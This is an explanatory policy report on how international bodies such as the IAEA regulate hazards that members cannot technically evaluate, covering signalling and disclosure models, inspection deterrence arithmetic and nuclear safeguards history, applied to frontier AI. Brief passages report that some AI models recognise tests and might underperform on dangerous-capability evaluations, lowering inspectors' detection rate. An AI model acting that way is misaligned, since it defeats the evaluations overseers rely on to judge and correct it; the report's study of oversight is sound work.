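# Can international institutions regulate risks their members cannot technically evaluate?

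## What must an international body and its members be able to judge?

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 scientists and other experts working under a UN mandate, reported in July 2026 that most governments do not have the specialists they would need to judge frontier AI models, and that this is true even of many rich countries. It added that most UN members depend on systems that they "cannot build, inspect, audit or fully adapt to local context". When the United Nations (2026) released the report, Secretary-General António Guterres said, "The world cannot govern what it cannot understand." Governments without this expertise would sit in any international body that regulated AI and vote on its rules, findings and penalties.

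States faced this difficulty before AI. They already use international institutions, meaning organisations and treaties through which they agree on common rules and monitor one another's compliance, to deal with nuclear material, modified organisms and greenhouse gases. Many member governments could not measure these hazards on their own, but they take part anyway, and some of the institutions have lasted for decades. Whether Guterres is right therefore depends on what "understand" has to mean and for whom, since an inspector, a delegate and a head of government do not need the same knowledge.

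### How states divide the work

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 and now with 182 member states, promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy and tries to keep it from being used for military purposes. Its inspectors run safeguards, the system for checking that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

The IAEA's founding Statute is a good guide to how an intergovernmental body is organized. All members meet once a year in a General Conference, where each has one vote. The Conference approves the budget and can suspend a member's privileges, but on most matters it only discusses and recommends. A smaller Board of Governors runs the Agency between these meetings. The secretariat, the permanent staff below the Board, is led by a Director General whom the Board appoints for four years with the Conference's approval. Technical competence is one of the main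 criteria for recruiting staff, who may not take instructions from any government and must not disclose industrial secrets they learn on the job. To examine a project that a member has proposed, the Agency may, with that member's agreement, send its own staff or hire qualified nationals of any member state.

The rules for choosing the Board explicitly account for unequal knowledge among members. The outgoing Board designates the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology, then adds the most advanced member from any of eight world regions not represented among the ten. The General Conference elects twenty-two more, taking regional balance into account. So some governments on the Board can always follow the evidence in detail. But these governments also tend to have large nuclear industries, which give them their own interests in what the Agency does.

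The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, a treaty in force since 2003, governs the movement of living modified organisms, such as genetically engineered seed, across borders. It leaves the technical judgement to the importing country. Before the first shipment of an organism meant for release into the environment, the exporting side must notify that country, which then uses a risk assessment to decide whether to let the organism in.

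The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN bodies created in 1988, is a scientific panel, a group of experts who assess evidence for governments but cannot make rules. It reviews published research instead of doing its own, and climate negotiators draw on its reports.

Frontier AI consists of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, nearly all of which come from a few companies in the United States and China. No international body has the power to inspect these models, so most governments rely on what the developers choose to tell them.

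A permanent staff makes the expert judgements on nuclear matters, each importing government makes them on modified organisms, and scientists from many countries make them on climate. For now, developers make most of the expert judgements on AI.

### The five tasks of regulation

Regulation can be divided into five tasks: setting a standard, gathering information, verifying it, deciding what it means, and enforcing the decision. A government therefore needs several abilities to regulate a technology. The tasks require quite different knowledge, which different people can hold.

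Whoever sets a standard has to know how the hazard causes harm and which quantity an inspector could measure, because a limit that nobody can measure is unenforceable. Specialists can do most of this drafting. But a standard also fixes how much risk people will bear in exchange for a benefit, which experiments cannot settle. Member governments have to decide that, so they must understand what they would lose under a stricter or looser rule, even if they could never have derived the number in it.

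Gathering information nearly always starts with a self-report, in which the state or company under oversight supplies information about its own hazard. Using a self-report well requires knowing what to ask for and noticing what is missing. Under Article VIII of the IAEA's Statute, each member "should make available" whatever information it judges would be helpful to the Agency. A government could comply with that clause and still hide something, but the safeguards system rests on firmer obligations.

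Verification means checking a self-report against evidence that its author does not control. It makes the heaviest technical demands, since whoever does it needs a method, instruments and access. Members can leave the work to the secretariat, provided that they agree to admit its inspectors. Article XII of the Statute, published in English in East Germany's law gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1974), makes inspectors responsible for obtaining and verifying a state's accounts of its nuclear material and for determining whether the state has kept to its agreement. If it has not, they report to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board, so a cautious Director General may not hold back an awkward finding.

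The Board then has to decide whether the state has broken its undertakings. Its members must judge how sure the inspectors are, whether an innocent explanation remains, and what would follow from a mistake in either direction, but they need not repeat any measurement. If the Board finds a breach, it calls on the state to remedy it at once.

Enforcement requires the least knowledge of the hazard and the most knowledge of the offender, including what it imports, whose goodwill it needs, and what it would hate to lose. The IAEA has few means of enforcement of its own. Its Statute directs it to notify the UN Security Council, which has the main responsibility for peace and security, of questions that fall to the Council. A country can enforce a decision by refusing to trade with the offender even if it has no nuclear physicists, and a country with thousands of them may prefer not to act.

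A government without laboratories can still help regulate risks through an international body. The body's members can hire people to draft standards, design reporting forms and carry out inspections. But they cannot hand over the decision without giving up their role as members, and to make it they must be able to judge the work of the people they hired.

### Direct and indirect evaluation

This report distinguishes two ways of judging a hazard. Direct evaluation means testing or measuring the hazard oneself, while indirect evaluation means judging whether someone else's report or test deserves trust, without repeating it. A chemist who analyses a water sample evaluates it directly. A mayor can evaluate it indirectly by asking which laboratory ran the analysis, who paid for it and whether a second laboratory got the same result, and may reach a sound conclusion without knowing any chemistry.

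The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson defended this second kind of judgement in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2012). She argued that policies based on complex science do not lose their democratic legitimacy just because ordinary citizens cannot assess the reasoning, so long as citizens can reliably tell whether trustworthy experts agree. She proposed that citizens consider scientists' expertise, their honesty, how responsibly they treat criticism, and whether there is a consensus. Active researchers in a field count for more than scientists from other fields, and a conflict of interest or a record of misconduct puts honesty in doubt. Responsible experts answer objections, share data and submit to peer review. Anderson tried her criteria on global warming and concluded that anyone with an ordinary education and access to the web could apply them easily.

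That may be too hopeful. Most people leave school without the training to read a survey of the technical literature or notice that a researcher has withheld data. Anderson noted that American opinion on global warming had drifted well away from the scientific consensus, so even where the test is easy, many people do not apply it or do not accept its result. Governments are better placed than private citizens because they can hire advisers, commission a second opinion and question the experts directly. But the best experts on a hazard may work for the state or company whose conduct is in question, a problem that Anderson's citizen mostly does not face.

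Anderson's criteria fit climate science well, since it has a large, mostly public literature and a consensus that outsiders can find. Frontier AI is a much harder case. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the companies that build the models also design most of the methods for evaluating their safety, a conflict of interest that should make outsiders wary. Many questions also have no consensus, and Anderson advises lay people to suspend judgement until one forms. A regulator can hardly do that, because the model goes on sale in the meantime. The panel calls this an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers need evidence before they act, but it may arrive too late for action to help.

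### Three reasons why a government cannot tell

When officials admit that they cannot assess a risk, they may be describing any of three problems, and solving one does not help with the others.

An expertise gap exists when a government lacks people who can understand the evidence. A patient has the same problem when they have their full blood-test results but need a doctor to explain them. A government with this gap needs to train, hire or borrow specialists. The panel found that even most advanced economies have too few technical staff to keep up with AI.

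An access gap occurs when evidence exists but its holder does not share it. If the seller of a used car refuses to let a mechanic look under the bonnet, hiring a better mechanic won't help. The buyer needs a right to inspect the car, or enough bargaining power to walk away. The panel reported that the law compels some disclosures in AI, but that government experts mostly see the test data developers choose to share. It contrasted this with medicines and aircraft, where independent third-party assessment is standard.

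A knowledge gap exists when nobody has a reliable method for measuring the risk. For example, no seismologist can tell a family moving to a city on a geological fault the date of the next large earthquake. The remedies are research and, until it succeeds, a margin of safety such as a strict building code. Several of the panel's findings on AI describe knowledge gaps. Models now score almost perfectly on many of the standard tests, so these tests no longer distinguish a very capable model from an even better one. Some models can recognise that they are being tested, and might lower their performance on a test of dangerous abilities. Developers face these problems as much as governments do, so governments could not solve them by forcing developers to hand over every file.

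Confusing a lack of expertise with a lack of access to information wastes effort. Training officials helps if expertise is missing, but if a company refuses to share its data, the trained officials will have nothing to examine. Although open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, remove much of the access problem, a ministry with no engineers gains little from them.

The gaps can also depend on one another. Some researchers try to detect dishonesty in a model by training a second program on its internal activity, which might one day narrow the knowledge gap. But the panel pointed out that independent evaluators can't check such a detector on a closed model without deeper access than they normally get. Here the access gap helps keep the knowledge gap open, so it would be a mistake to wait for the science before asking for access.

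### Two views of delegation

Scholars of government have given two quite different accounts of what happens when people who lack knowledge put others in charge.

It is not unusual for governments to delegate technical judgments they cannot make themselves. Legislators who have never run a clinical trial set up agencies to approve medicines. In *Delegation under anarchy* (2006), the political scientists Hawkins, Lake and colleagues applied this reasoning to international organisations. They defined delegation as a conditional grant of authority from a principal (here, the member states) to an agent (the organisation), which the principal can revoke. Agents may shirk, by putting in little effort, or shift policy towards their own preferences, so principals choose them carefully, monitor them and punish lapses. Hawkins and colleagues found that states control international organisations in much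 the same ways as domestic politicians control their own agencies, and concluded that good delegation is not inherently harder to design abroad than at home. Their framework assumes that the principal can somehow notice when things go wrong, even if it is not fully informed.

The second account, Nolan McCarty's *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* (2017), begins with that assumption. It presents a mathematical model in which a legislature decides whether to let an agency regulate a firm. The firm knows most about what different policies would do, and the agency can learn only by watching how the firm regulates itself. The more complex the subject, the closer the outcome is to what the firm wanted. Being tougher does not necessarily help, because when the agency's aims differ from the firm's, the firm fears that the agency will use the results against it. It then puts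 less effort into regulating itself, which leaves the agency less to learn from. On this view, a body that does not understand its subject may keep its formal powers while the regulated party in effect makes the choices.

McCarty's result comes from a model of a national agency, so it shows what follows from certain conditions, but not how often they hold. Hawkins and colleagues wrote about members and the organisation they create, whereas McCarty wrote about a regulator and the firm it oversees. An international body has both relationships, and it could succeed in the first and fail in the second. Its secretariat could be loyal and diligent but know only what the regulated party has told it. Whether McCarty's result applies therefore depends largely on his premise that the regulator has no independent source of knowledge. A nuclear inspector who sends a sample to the Agency's own laboratory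 has such a source, unlike an official who relies on a developer's account of its own safety tests.

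## When can a regulator trust a report it cannot check?

An official who has only a company's own account of its product can still ask what the company would have gained by giving a different account. Economists have studied this question since the early 1980s, using models in which a sender knows something and a receiver must act on what the sender reports. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* explains that most of these models belong to one of two families, those in which the sender can claim anything and those in which the sender can withhold evidence but cannot lie about it. A report to a regulator usually contains both kinds of message, such as a paragraph about how seriously the company takes safety and a table of results from tests that another laboratory could repeat.

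### Claims that nobody can check

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed what economists now call cheap talk, meaning messages that the receiver cannot check and that the sender can send, true or false, without expense or penalty. Suppose that a company has developed a pesticide and a regulator must decide how widely farmers may use it, on a scale from 0 (nowhere) to 1 (everywhere). The right level depends on how safe the pesticide is. The company knows this level, but the regulator knows only that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The regulator wants to permit the right level, while the company wants somewhat more, by an amount b called its bias. Both sides know b. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the decision and the level it wanted.

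The regulator cannot correct for the bias by subtracting it. Say the bias b is 0.1 and the company reports 0.6 when the right level is 0.5. If the regulator deducts 0.1 from every report, the company does better by reporting 0.7. The regulator then deducts 0.2, the company adds another 0.1, and soon the reports carry no information.

A vaguer report can still be credible. Crawford and Sobel showed that in any equilibrium, where neither side would gain by changing its behaviour alone, the sender in effect divides the scale into intervals and reveals only which one contains the truth. Kono and Kandori (2021) found and corrected errors in the original proof, but the theorem still holds.

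In *Lecture 4*, Wolitzky (2024) works out where the boundaries fall in this case. A company exactly on a boundary must be indifferent between the decisions on either side, since otherwise nearby companies would switch messages. The regulator permits the midpoint of whichever interval the company reports. Together these conditions make each interval 4b longer than the one below it. With N intervals, the extra lengths add up to 2N(N−1)b. The scale has length 1 and the first interval must take up some of it, so N distinct messages are possible only if 2N(N−1)b < 1.

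When b is 0.1, the left-hand side is 0.4 for two messages and 1.2 for three, so the company can send only two, in effect "low" and "high", with the boundary at 0.3. After "low" the regulator permits 0.15, and after "high" it permits 0.65. A company whose pesticide merits 0.25 would like 0.35, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it reports "low" and admits that the product is fairly dangerous. With a bias of 0.01, the company can use up to seven messages. With a bias of 0.25 or more, it cannot use even two, and the regulator learns nothing from the report.

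Bad news is more precise than good news here, because "low" narrows the true value to a range of 0.3, while "high" leaves a range of 0.7. The company also suffers from its lack of credibility. Compared with no report, the two messages cut the regulator's average squared error from 0.083 to 0.031, and the company's average loss falls by the same amount. The company would gladly commit to an honest check before it knew how its products would turn out.

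Similar interests make trust possible but do not guarantee it. Wolitzky points out that there is always another equilibrium in which the sender's report is uninformative and the receiver ignores it. Giving the regulator a little expertise may also help less than expected. In *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information*, Moreno de Barreda (2010) models a receiver with its own imperfect measurement and finds that this can make the sender's report less informative.

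A report can be more credible when the sender knows about more than one thing. In an example that Wolitzky takes from the economists Chakraborty and Harbaugh, a seller has two goods and wants to sell one of them, no matter which. Nobody would believe the seller's praise for either good, but the seller has no reason to lie about which is better. Ranking them truthfully raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds and also benefits the buyer. A regulator might likewise believe a company about which of two products is safer, if the company earns the same from both. Wolitzky doubts that the result is robust, because even a slight preference for selling one of the goods could determine what the seller says.

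### Evidence that anyone can check

A company that can prove what it says can convince its regulator, and the regulator can also learn from what the company leaves out. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a monopolist who sells closed boxes that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller may write anything true on a box, such as "at least six apples", or nothing at all. A buyer who reads "at least six" can infer that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, the buyer can infer that a box without a label is empty. Since buyers assume the worst that a label allows, the seller does best by stating the exact number.

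Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for what he called persuasion games, in which an interested party chooses which facts to show a decision-maker. His examples included a regulated firm and its regulator. If the regulator treats anything the firm withholds as unfavourable, the firm's best strategy is to disclose everything. People seem to grasp at least part of this. Frechette (2017) presented laboratory experiments in which senders were more informative and receivers more receptive when the rules made messages verifiable.

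The result depends on strong assumptions: the seller knows what is in the box, buyers know that the seller knows, and checking a label takes no money or effort. Grossman contrasted a diamond's weight, which is easy to check, with a doctor's research on ulcers, which a patient might need four years of medical school to understand. The doctor could instead say "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world," but that is too vague for anyone to verify. For a government with an expertise gap, much of a technical report is true and relevant but, like the doctor's research, too hard to check. Milgrom added that his model in effect lets the buyer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know."

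Silence is harder to interpret when a company may have nothing to report. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) uses this to explain why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts. Investors cannot be sure that a silent manager has a forecast. Suppose that half of pesticide makers have tested their product's effect on bees, that scores are spread evenly from 0 (deadly) to 1 (harmless), and that a company can prove its score but cannot prove that it has none. The regulator assigns every silent company the average score of the silent group, t, so a tested company will reveal its score only if it is above t. The silent group consists of the untested companies, whose products average 0.5, and the tested companies below t, whose products average t/2. Setting the group's average equal to t gives t² + 2t − 1 = 0, so t is about 0.41.

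In this example 71% of companies say nothing, and nearly three in ten of those are hiding a bad result. The regulator therefore judges untested companies too harshly and companies hiding bad results too leniently. As more companies test, fewer bad results are hidden, but the improvement is slow. If 90% of companies have tested their product, those with results below 0.24 still say nothing, and even at 99% those with results below 0.09 stay silent.

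A company can also deliberately avoid learning about a risk. Pei (2015), in *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition*, changed Crawford and Sobel's model so that the sender must spend resources to acquire information, and concluded that a sender with reason to withhold something investigates less. The regulator may then receive a report that discloses everything the company found but rests on little investigation, much as the agency in McCarty's model had less to learn from a wary firm. A regulator can remove the excuse of not knowing by making the bee test compulsory, since even a non-biologist can notice that a required result is missing.

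Compulsory disclosure can cause the opposite problem by producing more evidence than an official can read. Milgrom examined a buyer who can take in only k of the N facts available, and found an equilibrium in which the seller always shows the k most favourable ones. For example, if a company runs ten independent tests, each equally likely to score anywhere from 0 to 1, and the official has time to read two, the company will typically show scores of about 0.91 and 0.82. An official who takes these as representative will estimate the average at 0.86. An official who knows no more biology, but knows that the company ran ten tests, can infer that the other eight scored below 0.82 and so average about 0.41, which brings the overall estimate down to the correct figure of 0.5. Milgrom suggested that others study what happens when the buyer cannot verify N.

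When quality is too hard to verify, Grossman proposed looking at what happens later. Buyers cannot judge how well a manufacturer built a car, but they can see whether it breaks down, so a full warranty can take the place of technical evidence. If a seller offers only partial cover, buyers should suspect that the seller expects breakdowns. A regulator could similarly require a company to insure against harm or deposit money that it loses if harm occurs. That works for frequent failures with a clear cause, but much less well for a disaster that would cost more than the company owns or that nobody could trace back to it.

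### Parties with opposing interests

Courts rely on each side to bring up what the other leaves out. Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked whether this protects a decision-maker who is not good at inferring what has been left out. In their model, too, the parties supply verifiable information but may withhold some of it. A sophisticated decision-maker who knows the relevant issues and the parties' motives may not need competition between parties, because suspicion of one party can be enough. Competition does not generally protect an unsophisticated decision-maker, but it can if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. According to Gentzkow and Kamenica, the central condition is that, whatever the truth is, at least one party must want it known.

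Suppose that the pesticide company and a beekeepers' association both have the results of the same ten field trials, and the bees survived in six of them. The regulator estimates the danger from whichever trials it sees. If only the company gives evidence, it submits the six good trials and the regulator concludes that the pesticide is harmless. If the beekeepers also give evidence, they submit the other four, and the regulator reaches the right figure without asking why each side chose its trials. The company would likewise correct a regulator that had seen only the four bad trials.

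If a distributor that earns a commission on every sale replaced the beekeepers, the regulator would still have two sources, but neither would want it to see the four bad trials, even if they disliked each other. The beekeepers wouldn't help either if the company paid them to keep quiet or never let them see the data. The regulator therefore learns little about how far to trust its sources by counting them. Countries that export the same dangerous product compete for customers but often share an interest in lenient rules, and the same may be true of AI developers.

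Competition is less effective when the rivals can offer only opinions. Wolitzky describes a scheme in which a regulator asks two senders for the same figure and, if their answers differ, makes a decision that both would hate, so neither can gain by lying alone. But two honest laboratories rarely get exactly the same result, and the regulator would punish them for the difference. In *Coordination-Free Equilibria in Cheap Talk Games*, Lu (2017) considered only equilibria that hold up when senders observe the truth with some error. Full revelation was no longer possible, however wide the range of possible truths, and a receiver did best to consult senders with small biases in opposite directions. A regulator seeking an unsupported estimate is therefore better off asking two moderates who lean different ways than two fierce opponents, although such opponents are a good source of documents.

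Adding sources can even leave a regulator worse off. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, showed that this can happen when disclosing verifiable information is costly, because each source may disclose less when others are disclosing too. For example, a small environmental group that must pay a laboratory to support its case might well leave the expense to a bigger group.

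### Inspections and penalties

A regulator can also send someone to look. Suppose that the pesticide company's licence forbids it to dump waste in a river, and that dumping would save it an amount g. Let q be the chance of an inspection and d the chance that an inspection detects the dumping. A company that escapes detection keeps g, while one that inspectors catch loses the gain and pays a penalty p. On average dumping is worth g − qd(g + p), so cheating does not pay if

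qd ≥ g/(g + p).

With a gain of 1 and a penalty of 4, the right-hand side is 0.2. If inspectors detect 80% of violations, the regulator has to inspect 25% of the time. If the company learns to hide its waste and detection falls to 25%, the regulator has to inspect 80% of the time. Below a detection rate of 20%, even constant inspection is not enough. An AI model that behaves better when it recognises a test lowers the detection rate d, much like a polluter that cleans up before an inspection.

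A state or company that refuses entry creates an access gap, which lowers q. Poor training or poor instruments lower d, and if nobody knows how to detect the violation, d may be close to zero even for the best inspectors. The penalty, p, depends on politics. In principle, a heavier penalty can make up for weak detection. With q at 50% and d at 10%, a penalty of 19 times the gain would be enough to deter. But an international body can seldom threaten a penalty that large, especially against a powerful member.

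Members must also act on what the inspectors find. If they punish only half of the proven violations and let offenders keep the gain from the rest, the effect is the same as if the inspectors had missed half of the violations they found. In the first case, the required inspection rate doubles from 25% to 50%. If members punish fewer than a quarter, no inspection rate is high enough, even though the inspectors still detect 80% of violations.

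False alarms also reduce the reward for honesty, because they punish honest companies. Suppose that one in ten inspections of an innocent company ends in a wrongful penalty. With detection at 80%, the necessary inspection rate rises from 25% to about 28%. With detection at 25%, no inspection rate is high enough, although 80% would be enough without false alarms. The governments that vote on a finding therefore need to know how often the inspectors' method misses a violation and how often it raises a false alarm. Their delegates can ask for both figures without knowing how the instruments work.

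All this assumes that the offender weighs gains against losses and has a fair idea of both. A government that believes its survival depends on a weapon may value the gain g so highly that no realistic penalty would deter it. The regulator also has to keep inspecting after years of finding nothing, even though its members will be tempted to save the money.

Penalties can deter misconduct that the regulator never observes. In *Relying on the Information of Interested—and Potentially Dishonest—Parties*, Sanchirico proposed a model in which the fine depends on the evidence the regulated party presents, and the cost of producing that evidence depends on how the party behaved. For instance, a company that has disposed of its waste properly all year can immediately hand over a consistent set of receipts, while a company that dumped its waste would have to forge dozens of them and persuade carriers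 to confirm each one. If failure to produce the receipts brings a fine, honest conduct can cost the company less, even if the regulator never finds out what happened to the waste. Sanchirico concluded that finding the truth has no direct role in deterrence, and that evidence nobody can falsify is unlikely to be the best choice. An official with modest training can check receipts, though someone still has to work out which documents are hard to forge.

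### Experts as advisers and as agents

These models assume that the regulator's aims are fixed and that it lacks only facts. Political scientists who study international bodies have questioned this. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, argued for the importance of epistemic communities, which are networks of experts with recognised knowledge of a policy problem. According to the *Introduction*, governments facing a complex issue turn to these experts for advice, and how the experts present the issue can shape what a state takes its own interests to be. The experts explain causes and effects, frame the debate, propose policies and pick out points for negotiation. Their influence lasts mainly through the institutions they help to create.

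A delegate may not know whether their country stands to lose from a pollutant until a scientist explains how it spreads. If scientists in many countries explain it the same way, their governments may find it easier to agree. But members of one profession may share a mistaken belief, such as that their technology is basically benign. If a government that cannot evaluate the hazard consults five of them, it still has not heard from parties with opposing interests, even if each of the five is independent.

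Expert communities may also be less united than they look. Adler (1992) studied the American arms-control specialists whose ideas became the basis for negotiations with the Soviet Union on limiting ballistic missile defences. He suggested that this community was several factions that shared some common ground against intellectual and political rivals. Experts who agree in public may therefore support the same policy for different reasons, and outsiders could mistake this for a consensus on the science. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, complained that the concept had barely developed since 1992, and that most research focused narrowly on groups of scientists and on single cases. Single cases are poor evidence of how often experts succeed, even when they show how experts influenced a treaty.

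The principal-agent theory that Hawkins, Lake and colleagues applied to international organisations assumes that members already know what they want. An international body answers to many members, which makes its staff harder to control. If the staff favour a policy that half the members like, there may be no majority to reverse it, even when the other half can see what has happened. Members who cannot follow the technical work may also wait for the people harmed to complain. That is sensible for a delayed payment, but not for a hazard that nobody notices until it is too late. Haas's account raises a deeper difficulty, because if experts help to shape what members want, the members' satisfaction is weak evidence that the experts have served them well.

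Members also have to choose how much decision-making power to delegate. A regulator can discount the advice it receives, which gives the adviser a reason to slant it. Wolitzky notes that a receiver who can commit in advance to how it will respond can achieve more outcomes than one who only listens, which is an argument for delegation. Deimen and Szalay (2017) offer a counterargument, based on a model in which the expert also chooses what to study. An expert with the power to decide learns what serves the expert's own aims, whereas one who has to persuade somebody else may gather information that is equally useful to both. When that happens, asking for advice works better than delegating. This favours the arrangement in the IAEA's Statute, under which inspectors report and the Board decides, at least where the staff have some freedom over what to investigate.

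### When indirect evaluation works

A government that cannot check a report itself has to know what the author stands to gain. It can give weight to an admission that hurts the author. It should give little weight to reassurance from an author with a large stake in the decision, unless the reassurance rests on evidence that someone else could check.

To put much trust in a report it cannot check, a government needs a list of the tests the author had to run, written before the results were known. Without one, it cannot tell whether a missing result was withheld or the test was never run, or whether two good scores were the only two or the best of ten. Writing the list takes expertise, but an international body can hire specialists to do this once and then use the list for years. The government also needs a person or group with access to the same data who would benefit from exposing a false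 report.

Inspectors need testing too. Members can plant violations without telling the inspectors where they are, or send samples with known contents to a laboratory. If the inspectors find sixteen of twenty planted violations, d is about 0.8, and if they find five, it is about 0.25. Including clean sites shows how often the inspectors raise false alarms. Members can count the results themselves, but the estimate of d is accurate only if the planted violations are as well hidden as real ones. Members can also judge from their own past votes whether they will punish an offender.

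These checks work only if someone has a sound method of measurement. If nobody does, there is no useful test to make compulsory, a rival has nothing to submit, and no one knows how to plant a realistic violation. Indirect evaluation can get a government past an expertise gap, and past an access gap if the government has the bargaining power to demand the evidence. It cannot close a knowledge gap, but it can help a government recognise one if the government asks whether the experts can say how often their method is wrong.

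## How do nuclear inspectors check what states declare?

A nuclear weapon needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and inspectors can weigh both. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment plants raise that share to between 3% and 5% for most power reactors and to about 90% for weapons. Plutonium forms in reactor fuel, and extracting it requires dissolving the used fuel in a reprocessing plant. Both routes take specialised equipment, so a government that knew where all the plants and material were could largely work out who could build a bomb.

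The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Every other party promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and must sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement, under which it declares all its nuclear material to the IAEA and lets inspectors check the declaration. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Implementation Guide for States with Small Quantities Protocols* (2013), more than 100 of these parties have very little nuclear material. They benefit mainly from inspections of other states, which assure them that a neighbour's uranium is where it was declared to be.

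### From the state's books to the inspector's visit

Safeguards begin with the state's own bookkeeping. The operator of a reactor or fuel factory weighs, counts and logs its nuclear material. A national authority collects these records and sends the IAEA an initial report on all nuclear material in the country, followed by reports of later changes and of each stock-take. The IAEA guide recommends keeping this authority separate from the organisations that promote or use nuclear energy, because they could pressure it. The guide also contains blank forms and completed examples, so an official in a country whose only uranium is the shielding in a hospital machine can probably fill in the forms without a physicist's help.

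The state also supplies design information for each facility, such as the layout, the capacity and the path that material takes. Inspectors use it to decide where to measure and where to put cameras. They visit the building to confirm that it matches the drawings, since an undeclared pipe could carry material around the measuring points. Under the original rule, a state could wait until 180 days before the first nuclear material arrived, when a plant may be nearly finished. A later version, modified Code 3.1, requires the information as soon as the state decides to build.

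Inspectors then compare the operator's logs with the state's reports, and the reports with the material. They can check a random sample of the material instead of measuring all of it. Suppose a store holds 300 identical canisters, and a thief would have to empty ten of them to get enough for a bomb. If inspectors open 60 canisters at random, they have about a 90% chance of finding at least one empty one. A thief could instead take a little from every canister, so inspectors also weigh some of them precisely and send small samples to a laboratory.

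Inspectors use seals and cameras to avoid repeating their measurements at every visit. After measuring a container, they close it with a seal that nobody can open without leaving a trace. Traditional metal seals have a random pattern of marks on the inside, which inspectors record before fitting the seal and check when they remove it, so a state cannot secretly substitute a copy. Cameras record the routes anyone would have to use to move the material. As long as the seals are intact and the cameras keep running, the IAEA has what it calls continuity of knowledge and can rely on its earlier measurements. If either fails, inspectors may have to measure again.

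Environmental samples can reveal nuclear material that a state did not declare. An inspector wipes a cotton cloth over a wall, a floor or a piece of equipment, and a laboratory searches the dust for particles of uranium or plutonium, many of them about a thousandth of a millimetre across. The isotopes in a single uranium particle show whether the uranium is enriched and how far. Removing every particle from a building is very difficult.

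In 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications, collected nearly 1,000 samples and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). It also maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images.

### The material balance

Inspectors can count fuel rods, but in many plants uranium or plutonium flows as a powder, liquid or gas. There they have to measure it, and every measurement has an error. For each part of a plant and each period, they calculate

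material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − removals − closing stock.

If a fuel factory starts the year with 500 kg of uranium, receives 2,000 kg and ships 1,900 kg, it should have 600 kg left. If the stock-take finds 597 kg, 3 kg are unaccounted for. The 3 kg may be stuck inside the pipes or the result of a measurement error, or someone may have taken them.

The IAEA judges such differences against a "significant quantity", roughly the amount that could be enough for a bomb, allowing for waste in manufacture. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235. The thresholds are not especially cautious, since the Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium.

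A large reprocessing plant might handle 800 tonnes of used fuel a year, about 1% of it plutonium, so some 8,000 kg of plutonium would pass through it annually. If the material balance has a standard error of 1% of that flow, the error is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. If inspectors accept a 5% chance of a false alarm each year, they would raise an alarm only when more than about 132 kg appeared to be missing. If someone stole one significant quantity, 8 kg, over the year, the chance of an alarm would be about 6%, hardly more than if nothing had been stolen. Inspectors would have a 95% chance of detecting a theft only if it exceeded 260 kg.

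More frequent balances help somewhat. In one month about 667 kg pass through the plant, with an error of 6.7 kg. Under the same alarm rule, inspectors would catch a thief who took 8 kg that month about a third of the time. But with twelve independent tests a year, a plant with no theft would set off at least one false alarm in nearly half of all years. A thief who took two thirds of a kilogram each month would still be very hard to detect.

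So even the best-understood hazard that an international body oversees has a small knowledge gap. With a 1% error, this plant's accounts cannot be precise enough to reveal that one bomb's worth of material is missing, however much access the state allows, so the IAEA also uses other evidence. Shimizu (2026) told the Board in *Statement by Minister SHIMIZU Chitaru at the IAEA Board of Governors Meeting* that Japan and the Agency jointly run an on-site laboratory at Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant, where instruments also take measurements with no inspector present. A thief there would have to get past cameras and radiation monitors as well as the accountants.

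### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Until the 1990s, these methods served almost entirely to check material and sites that a state had declared. Iraq was a party to the NPT, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, where they found the declared material in place. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council ordered it to give up any nuclear weapons programme and let inspectors go wherever they wished. The inspectors found that Iraq had secretly employed thousands of people to work on several ways of enriching uranium. One method used huge magnets to separate the isotopes. The United States had given it up after the 1940s as too inefficient, so few people were looking for it. In June 1991 Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots while inspectors photographed a convoy of trucks carrying the equipment away.

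Iraq had done some of the secret work at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings that the inspectors did not visit because Iraq had declared no nuclear material there. It had also begun a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from safeguarded reactor fuel, but the war cut the programme short.

The inspectors' earlier measurements had been correct. Their method had a good chance of detecting the removal of declared material but almost no chance of detecting a separate programme. A government that read only the IAEA's satisfactory annual result could easily have missed this limitation. The IAEA already had the formal power to request a special inspection at an undeclared site, but it had never used that power to look for a hidden plant.

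Better analysis soon helped inspectors expose a false declaration by North Korea. In 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once. Laboratory analysis of the inspectors' samples indicated that it had done so several times. The United States supplied satellite photographs of two sites where North Korea appeared to be hiding nuclear waste, and the IAEA asked to inspect them. North Korea refused. The inspectors had closed much of the knowledge gap that the Iraqi case had exposed, but they could not get access to the sites.

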